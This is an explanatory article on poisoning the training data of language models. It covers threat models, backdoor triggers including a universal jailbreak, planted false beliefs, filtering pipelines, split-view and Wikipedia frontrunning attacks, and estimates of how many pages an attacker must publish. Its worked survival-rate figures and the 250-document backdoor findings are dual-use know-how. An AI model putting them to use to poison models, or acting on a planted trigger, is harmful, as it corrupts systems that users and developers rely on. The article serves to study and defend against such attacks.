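# Poisoning the training data of language models: how it works, and Bruce Schneier's warnings about it

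## What training data poisoning is

Training data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mostly from text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can therefore sometimes poison a model by publishing text where its developer is likely to collect it, without breaking into the developer's computers.

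Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. The report is the current edition, published in March 2025, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2.

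Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, is among those who have warned about poisoned training data. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where he is a fellow, says he has written more than a dozen books and testified before Congress, and that his newsletter and blog have over 250,000 readers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Bruce Schneier* page, he once served on the board of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for the study of codes and ciphers.

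### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. Training means showing the model real text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, for a text of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the training procedure lowers the quantity

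L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which engineers call the loss. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after the words "The capital of France is". The loss at that point is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. After many pages that continue the sentence the same way, the probability might be 0.95 and the loss about 0.05. If the pages had "Lyon" in that place, the arithmetic would be the same. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or to who wrote the page, and poisoning depends on that.

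In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a 520-billion-parameter model may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power. Assuming 500 tokens a page, that is 22 billion pages, so the developer's staff can read only a tiny fraction of them. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

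Post-training turns the base model into a better assistant. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as their example. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on a small, carefully made set of requests with ideal answers, still by next-token prediction. People then compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts, and training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly.

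At several of these points, the data comes from people the developer does not know. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that public discussion areas on other people's pages are a feasible route, so an attacker does not need to own a website. Fine-tuning examples often come from paid crowdworkers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such contributions as hard to vet. Preference comparisons may also come from many participants.

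*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, saying that attacks on post-training assume access that ordinary web users lack. The two accounts are compatible, because crowdworkers are not ordinary web users in this sense. Somebody admits them to the project and can, at least in principle, check their work or dismiss them, while someone who publishes a web page needs no such admission. Pretraining is therefore the easiest stage for an attacker to gain access to, although a fine-tuning set is far smaller and each example in it affects the assistant's behavior more directly.

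### What the attacker can change, know and want

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. NIST uses the term "model poisoning" when the adversary tampers with the model's parameters or the training procedure, for example by offering a doctored model for others to download. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, and complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both.

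Some writers use "poisoning" more broadly. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for a national-security audience, includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" that a system consults while answering. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends the term to an assistant's stored memories and even to benchmark construction. The narrow sense is better for judging how serious the threat is, because we can learn very little from an experiment on a search index about how training on poisoned data changes a model. A policymaker may still have good reason to prefer the broad sense, since the user gets a corrupted answer either way.

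Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, the assumptions they make about the attacker, starting with what the attacker can change. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning data, the attacker can only add a small number of request-and-answer pairs to an otherwise honest set. If the honest set has N examples and the attacker adds M, the poison count is M and the poisoning rate is M / (N + M). With 250 poisoned examples in a total of one million, the rate is 0.025 per cent. Whether success depends on the count or the rate is a large question, and Souly and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. An attacker might also delete data, which Fendley and colleagues think researchers have neglected.

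Language models are easier to poison in one respect than older classification systems, such as those that sort pictures. An attacker may be able to submit a picture to such a system without controlling its label, a limit that NIST treats as a separate item in the threat model. Pretraining a language model uses no separate labels, because the correct answer at each point is the next token in the text. Whoever writes the text therefore supplies both the input and the answer.

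Attackers differ in how much they know about the model they are trying to poison. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about them, with a range of gray-box cases in between. Someone posting on the web is usually close to the black-box end, but many experiments give the attacker more knowledge than that. Fendley and colleagues point out that papers on data poisoning often assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it. A high success rate under that assumption shows what a well-informed attacker can achieve, and someone who can only post web pages should expect a lower one.

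As for what attackers want, the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by the property they violate:

- availability, when users can no longer get dependable service from the system;
- integrity, when the system produces output that serves the attacker's purpose (in security generally, integrity means that data and systems are correct and that nobody has improperly changed them);
- privacy, when the system gives away restricted information;
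- misuse, when somebody gets around the restrictions that the owner has put on the system.

Poisoning can serve any of the four.

Whatever their purpose, most attackers want the model to look normal outside the cases they target. Developers test a new model before release, and a sharp fall in its scores would prompt an investigation and probably another training run on different data. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks which degrade a classifier in general usually show up in its standard performance figures. A model that passes routine tests and misbehaves only in one narrow circumstance is much more likely to be released. The attacker also has to choose a trigger that is rare in normal use, since one that users kept hitting by accident would soon attract attention.

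### General damage, backdoors and false beliefs

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it makes the model unusable. Its standard example is a 2008 attack on spam filters, for which Nelson and colleagues designed training emails that counted as spam but contained many words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails started to reject legitimate mail too, which gives users good reason to switch it off.

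A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that an attacker could plant through the data for human-preference training. The model refuses dangerous requests as usual but complies whenever a certain word or phrase appears, so that phrase works as a universal jailbreak. A trigger can be a fixed string of characters or something more diffuse, such as the change in sentence structure that Fendley and colleagues give as an example.

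Someone still has to supply the trigger once the model is in use. The attacker can simply type the jailbreak phrase. To affect other people's conversations, the attacker needs a trigger that those people will type of their own accord, such as the name of a politician or a company.

The third aim is to plant a false belief, which requires no trigger. For example, an attacker might fill the web with pages claiming that a certain pesticide is harmless to bees. If the attack works, every user who asks about that pesticide gets the false answer, however they phrase the question. *PoisonForge* tests a similar attack, in which the poisoned model inserts content chosen by the attacker into its answers for one kind of task and behaves normally on the others. The paper calls the poisoned training examples indistinguishable from honest ones because they contain no trigger. That claim seems a little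 strong. A reviewer who looks at examples one by one could plausibly miss them, but someone who counted how often a single brand name appeared across the whole set might well become suspicious.

NIST's nearest category for planted falsehoods is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, but the fit is loose. The category was developed around classifiers, where "a small number of inputs" might mean five particular photographs. When Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it for language models, they describe degraded answers to queries that contain a trigger word, which sounds much like a backdoor. In practice, a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, whereas anyone who asks about the subject can encounter a planted belief, so a sceptical user can also catch it.

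### Measuring success

Researchers measure poisoning attacks mainly with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Accuracy on clean prompts is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model still answers correctly. Fendley and colleagues prefer the broader term "clean performance", because many language model tasks have no single correct answer.

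A hypothetical test shows how the two are related. A tester gives each of three models 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 ordinary ones.

| Model | Planted behaviour on 100 triggered prompts | Correct answers on 100 ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 2 | 89 |
| Backdoored | 92 | 88 |
| Damaged in general | 2 | 55 |

The backdoored model has an attack success rate of 92 per cent and a clean accuracy of 88 per cent. A developer who ran only the ordinary prompts would have no reason to worry, because the difference between 88 and the clean model's 89 per cent is well within chance. The generally damaged model would fail the same check. Even a model trained on clean data sometimes shows the planted behaviour, so the attack accounts only for the rise from 2 to 92 per cent. With just 100 prompts, the true success rate could easily lie anywhere between 85 and 96 per cent.

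To test for a planted belief, which has no trigger, the tester asks questions on the target subject and counts the answers that contain the falsehood. Questions on other subjects serve as the ordinary prompts for comparison.

Papers also measure attacks by their persistence and stealth. Persistence is how well the planted behaviour survives further training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use "stealthy" for poison that is hard to detect, and others for attacks that alter only a small fraction of the data. An attack can easily meet one definition without meeting the other, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

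### Where poisoning ends

Poisoning differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while in use. For example, a web page may contain a sentence telling an assistant to recommend a certain shop, and the assistant may follow it when summarising the page. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no reliable mark to tell them apart. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker must control, which is training data for poisoning and a resource the model consults at runtime for this indirect form of prompt injection.

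Many assistants search the web or a document store before they answer, and a false page can make the answer wrong even without a hidden instruction. Some researchers call the planting of such pages "knowledge base poisoning", which invites confusion with training data poisoning. Retrieving a false page or a hidden instruction does not change the model, so once the page is removed, it no longer affects new answers. A poisoned model, by contrast, brings what it has learned to every conversation, and deleting the source has no effect until the developer trains it again. The same page can be retrieved as a search result now and used as training data later.

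Poisoning differs from honest error only in intent. The web is full of mistakes that nobody planted, and a model can learn them just as well. A model can also hallucinate, which means making up falsehoods that were never in the data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination as mainly a reliability problem because it involves no active attacker. These causes can be very hard to tell apart from the outside, so a single false answer is weak evidence of an attack. Model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on text written by earlier models and lose some of the variety of human writing, is also weak evidence of an attack. It results from data damaged without an adversary, unless someone floods the web with machine-made text to cause it.

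Microsoft's chatbot Tay is close to the border between poisoning and prompt injection. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016, and it learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. The hostile text arrived through ordinary chat, as in a prompt injection, but it changed what the bot had learned, so Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world case of poisoning. They attribute the failure to online learning, in which a system is continuously updated from the people who use it. Tay's users could see within minutes whether their efforts were working, whereas someone who plants text for a pretraining run may not find out whether the developer collected it and whether it survived filtering until the finished model is public.

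## How poisoned text gets into training data

Developers process web pages in several stages before training a language model on them, and discard most of the pages. Commercial developers say little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its data and methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its family of open models, gives the number of web documents left after each step.

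| Step | Web documents left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.15 billion | 67% |

About one document in 80 reached the final mix. An attacker's page might well have a better chance than that, because the starting total includes spam, pages in other languages and many copies of the same text.

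### From the web to the training run

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. The institute took its web text from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes an archive of crawled pages. The institute used nothing crawled after 31 December 2024, so a page published after that date could not have entered the training data this way.

Many pages never make it into the archive. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving junk or false text to crawlers. Common Crawl had saved such text from only three of them. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, and one assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive held them without their content. Another returned only "too many requests" errors, one served ordinary blog posts, and the last was not in the archive.

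Extraction software then pulls the main text out of each saved page and drops menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements doesn't get through, because the saved page contains only an empty slot where the browser would load the advert. But when they replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text, 72 per cent of the replacements survived Resiliparse, the extraction tool that the institute uses. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, uses a different tool that is set to leave out comments, which should stop most attacks of this kind.

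Rule-based filters then discard pages from blocklisted sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) traces several of these rules to Gopher, an earlier language model, and calls them standard. The institute also dropped pages that its software did not recognise as English. Although these tests may catch gibberish, a fluent page with one false claim can pass all of them. In its comparison of pipelines, *CORTEX* (2026) lists no check of factual accuracy for C4 or DCLM, two widely used open datasets.

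Removing duplicates is a significant obstacle for attackers. An attacker who copies one poisoned page to 250 websites may end up with a single document in the training data. For *RefinedGAW*, this step alone cut 786 million extracted documents to 111 million. The institute also removed near-copies and long passages that recurred across otherwise different pages.

A quality classifier then scores every remaining page. The institute trained it to prefer text resembling certain collections of explanations and chatbot conversations, so a high score means a page reads like a helpful answer, whether or not it is true. Software also sorts the pages into 24 topics. To decide how much of each topic to use, the institute trained many small models on different mixtures and compared the results. The mixture it chose has far more science and software text than the web as a whole, so two pages of equal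 quality can have quite different chances of selection if their topics differ.

Within each topic, the developer leaves out low-scoring pages and repeats high-scoring ones. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the lowest 40 per cent are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times, so a single high-scoring poisoned page could appear several times. A selected page may still not be used in training, because the institute ended the main pretraining run of its larger model after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the mix.

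Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Someone who simply posts text on the web controls none of these steps. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for a more reliable way to poison training data. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the data and had studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could actually do so, and they found two weaknesses in data that a dataset's maintainers had already chosen to include.

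The first weakness affects datasets that contain only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each. Users download the contents themselves, perhaps years later, and may receive something different from what the maintainers saw. An attacker can exploit this by buying expired domains on the list and serving any image at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

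The researchers studied ten such datasets, all made up of images, and estimated that an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of each for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out in August 2022, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images and some of the domains hosting them had since expired. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the expired domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images.

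The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the older datasets and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message. They also examined two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, for each target. The image model they trained on it mislabelled the target picture as intended in six of ten cases. In nine of ten further cases, a safety filter using the model flagged a harmless picture as unsafe. The samples are small, but they show that an attacker can succeed by controlling the images without controlling the captions.

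Split-view poisoning matters less for language models because their developers mostly train on archived text. Buying a domain does not change the pages in Common Crawl's existing archives, so the new owner can influence only later crawls.

The second weakness concerns text directly. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But in 2022 the snapshot software worked through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually tell, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The researchers call this frontrunning.

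They estimated the share of edits that would get through as

A = (1/N) Σ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ),

where N is the number of articles, rᵢ is the probability that a volunteer reverts the edit to article i before the snapshot, and lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier raises r, and editing later makes it more likely that l is 1. With the best timing, A came to 0.065, which means that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier targets than the English one, and in the most exposed edition the figure was 25.3 per cent.

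Attackers are unlikely to reach such figures in practice. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, acknowledge that Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5 per cent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04 per cent of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, but that amounts to 4.24 million documents, and 6.5 per cent of them would be about 276,000. The institute used a snapshot from March 2023 for models it released in late 2025. A malicious edit in that snapshot would have stayed in the training text for more than two years, even if volunteers had quickly corrected the live article.

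### Which weaknesses remain

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found. To prevent split-view poisoning, they proposed that each index include a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets now have hashes for their images. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check files against these hashes, which protects anyone who turns it on when downloading a dataset that has them.

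However, checking images against their original hashes can reject harmless ones, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason, and three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

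The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The reply seems right if the question is whether real datasets are at risk, since even a well-known defence protects only the datasets that use it.

They suggested that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order over a full day, which they calculated would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

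Wikipedia's snapshot system has changed since then. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text snapshots as deprecated and offers a new kind of export. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, developers say they have also dropped the old schedule of the 1st and 20th of each month for some related database files. An attacker would have to work out the timing again. But a new timetable is a weaker defence than random order or a delay for review, and without evidence of either, the weakness may remain.

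Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare its pages with and nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole.

### Contractors, feedback, code and downloads

An attacker who uses any other route must also get poisoned text into the training data and then change the model with it. Researchers have demonstrated the second step much more often than the first.

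A dishonest contractor could plausibly poison the fine-tuning data it supplies to a developer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned examples changed how a model followed instructions. The experimenters put those examples into the data themselves, so the experiments do not measure how hard it would be to get them past the developer's checks.

The evidence on user feedback is similar. Researchers have used poisoned preference data to plant a universal jailbreak of the kind described earlier, but they again put the data directly into the training set. Microsoft's Tay shows that hostile users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them immediately. A chatbot is harder to attack if its developer reviews user ratings before training on them. Poisoning a current chatbot through its rating buttons is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

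Public code is more exposed because anyone can open an account on a site such as GitHub and publish there. GitHub code makes up 6.9 per cent of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. Researchers have shown that poisoned examples can make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. Zhang and colleagues tested whether bad code would pass the filters of StarCoder2, an open coding model. They collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty training data, and found defects in two-thirds of the code files they inspected. Yet 93.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain code passed the filters, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub files. The team took the code directly from the service and assumed that it could be placed in public repositories.

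Developers also build on one another's datasets. The scientific papers with mathematical notation in the Olmo 3 mix came from Proof-Pile-2, a collection that had taken them from another, RedPajama. A poisoned file in RedPajama could have ended up in the Olmo 3 mix unless somebody checked again. The split-view experiments are the best demonstration of this risk, although they used images.

Between pretraining and post-training, the institute trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens, including question-and-answer text derived from Reddit posts and reasoning written by other companies' models. If one of those models had a backdoor, its output might carry some trace of it into the new model, though this evidence shows only that this is plausible. There is stronger evidence that downloading a doctored model and building on it directly is dangerous. Graf and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment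 in which a backdoor in a pretrained language model carried over to tasks that other people later trained it for.

### How many pages an attacker must publish

Suppose that an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the number with which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor. Suppose also that one published page in 20 survives every step. Both numbers are assumptions. If n is the number of documents wanted and s is the survival rate, the attacker must publish

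n / s = 250 / 0.05 = 5,000 pages.

That is an average, so an attacker who published 5,000 pages would fall short about half the time. If each page survived independently of the others, about 5,500 pages would give a 95 per cent chance of reaching 250. But pages from one attacker tend to share a website and a style, so a single filter rule might remove nearly all of them or none.

Measured rates suggest that one in 20 is reasonable for some attacks and much too high for others. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In their simulation, 72 per cent of planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. A comment already on a suitable page therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of getting into the training data, and an attacker would need some 6,300 such comments to plant 250 documents. An attacker who tried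 crawled pages at random would succeed 0.13 per cent of the time and would need about 190,000 attempts. The researchers still consider this feasible with automated posting.

In a rare check against real data, Zhang and colleagues searched two releases of FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset, for text from a website that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Common Crawl had saved 36 of those pages in the crawls behind these releases, and one of them was in FineWeb. At that rate, an attacker would need about 9,000 saved pages to get 250 into the dataset, although one page out of 36 is too few for a reliable estimate.

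Even if 250 poisoned documents survive into the training data, they may not poison the model. The model must learn the planted behaviour from them, and the behaviour must survive post-training. Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, so their result does not show how many an attacker would have to publish. Zhang and colleagues followed text into datasets but did not train a model on it. An attacker on the open web has to get text into a dataset and also have the model learn from it.

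For commercial models, outsiders cannot measure the survival rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or store. A website's owner can see that a crawler visited, but not whether the company kept the page or trained on it. Questioning the finished model does not reveal this either. If the planted behaviour is missing, the filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them and learned too little. If a planted claim appears in an answer, the model may have retrieved it from the web rather than learned it in training.

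Open datasets are only a rough guide to what the companies do. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline for Common Crawl data, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous", and commercial pipelines may well resemble them. But small differences in the filters can matter a lot. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same Poison Fountain text through three open pipelines, 0.1 per cent of it got through DCLM's, 13.0 per cent through FineWeb's and 50.8 per cent through C4's. At those rates, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training data would have to publish about 500 pages to get them through C4's pipeline and 250,000 to get them through DCLM's.

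## Why a few hundred documents can be enough

The figure of 250 documents comes from a 2025 experiment that challenged what researchers had usually assumed, that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether a bigger training set needs more poison. If the requirement is a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker would have to publish more.

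Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The project was a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

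### The 72 training runs

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Engineers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data.

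In these four models, size and data grow together. If large models learn faster from few examples, that could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The researchers therefore also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

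The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model during pretraining. A tendency to write insecure code, by contrast, can usually be measured reliably only after the model is fine-tuned to write code.

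To detect gibberish automatically, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

or the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts that it had not trained on, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They considered a rise of more than 50 a successful attack, because at that point the text had visibly deteriorated.

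The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, the rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. This difference matters little in practice, because the output was unusable in either case.

With 500 poisoned documents in the data, all four models began to produce gibberish about a quarter of the way through training. With 250, the three larger models began about halfway through. In both cases, they had trained on between 100 and 150 poisoned documents by then, which would explain why 100 were too few. With 250, the smallest model began only about three-quarters of the way through, after roughly 190.

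The figure of 250 is the middle of the three document counts that the researchers tried, not a threshold. The true minimum for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The extra runs with the smaller models showed the same pattern. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Because the model's size stayed the same, faster learning by larger models can't explain this result. The result is good evidence that clean text does little to dilute this kind of poison, at least over a fourfold range in the amount of training text.

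### From documents to percentages

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

As a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. The same calculation for the other models shows how much the two ways of counting differ.

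| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For an attacker, this is the difference between a feasible project and a very large one. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for comments on suitable pages, the attacker would need 3.9 million comments instead of about 6,300. Both figures are probably too low, because a 1,680-token document is much longer than most comments.

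Anthropic plays down how much the finding helps attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting text into a training set, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The point about access is reasonable, but the 72 runs do not show that one enormous page would work as well as 250 separate ones, and developers' filters tend to discard very long pages. An attacker with many ordinary-looking pages may well be better off than one with a single huge page, and would benefit from knowing how few pages are needed.

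### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusual thing to plant, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers had published copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could resume pretraining from partway through.

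In one set of runs, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At each rate, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. In another set, they started from three copies of the model that had already been trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. (A batch is the group of examples that the training procedure processes before it adjusts the parameters.) All three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches of only poisoned examples.

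Each of those batches held 1,024 examples, so the models had seen roughly 4,100 poisoned examples by then. The Pythia tests support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they do not show that 250 are enough for language switching.

The number may be higher partly because the poison was crowded into a few batches. The researchers also tested batches that were 10, 25 and 50 per cent poison, and found that higher densities required more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that the model has to adjust its parameters on poisoned data a certain number of times in succession. About 1,000 poisoned examples produce only two such adjustments at a density of 50 per cent, but ten at 10 per cent. An attacker who posts text on the web cannot choose where it falls in training, but a few hundred documents among billions would almost never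 share a batch, and fewer poisoned examples are needed when they are spread out this way.

The next tests concerned fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A computer search for a formula that fitted the results produced

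attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−x), with x = 0.86^M,

where n is the total number of examples and M is the poison count. As M grows, x shrinks towards zero and the dataset's size stops mattering. According to this formula, a 50 per cent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. If the requirement were a fixed percentage, it would have risen from 17 to 1,700. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is best read as a summary of their experiments. It should not be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

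They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. In the language-switching test, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered more than the size of the dataset. When the researchers lowered the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Outsiders do not know what setting a developer uses, so they cannot know exactly how many poisoned examples an attack would need.

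In the Llama experiment, each poisoned example contained a harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer. For each of these, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger and with a refusal. When they added more clean data, they added only harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data barely reduces the poison's effect, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of adding thousands more refusals.

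### Why clean text does so little

The training loss suggests an explanation. If ε is the poisoning rate and θ stands for the model's parameters, the average loss splits into a clean part and a poisoned part:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ).

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use this form to study how poisoning degrades a model in general. The size of the clean part matters only if that part pulls the model away from the planted response. The form therefore doesn't by itself support the percentage view, even though the poisoned part counts for less as ε falls.

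Adding clean training data does little to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean text never contains the trigger, so the loss on that text doesn't depend directly on what the model writes after it. A model that writes gibberish after the trigger can still predict every clean page as well as before. Even another billion clean pages would include no example of how to continue correctly after the trigger.

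Meanwhile, each poisoned document moves the parameters a little towards the planted response. With a learning rate of η and a batch of B documents, one poisoned document contributes a step of roughly −η/B times its own gradient. The gradient points in the direction that raises the document's loss fastest, so the minus sign makes the step lower the loss. After M such documents, the total push is proportional to

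M × η / B.

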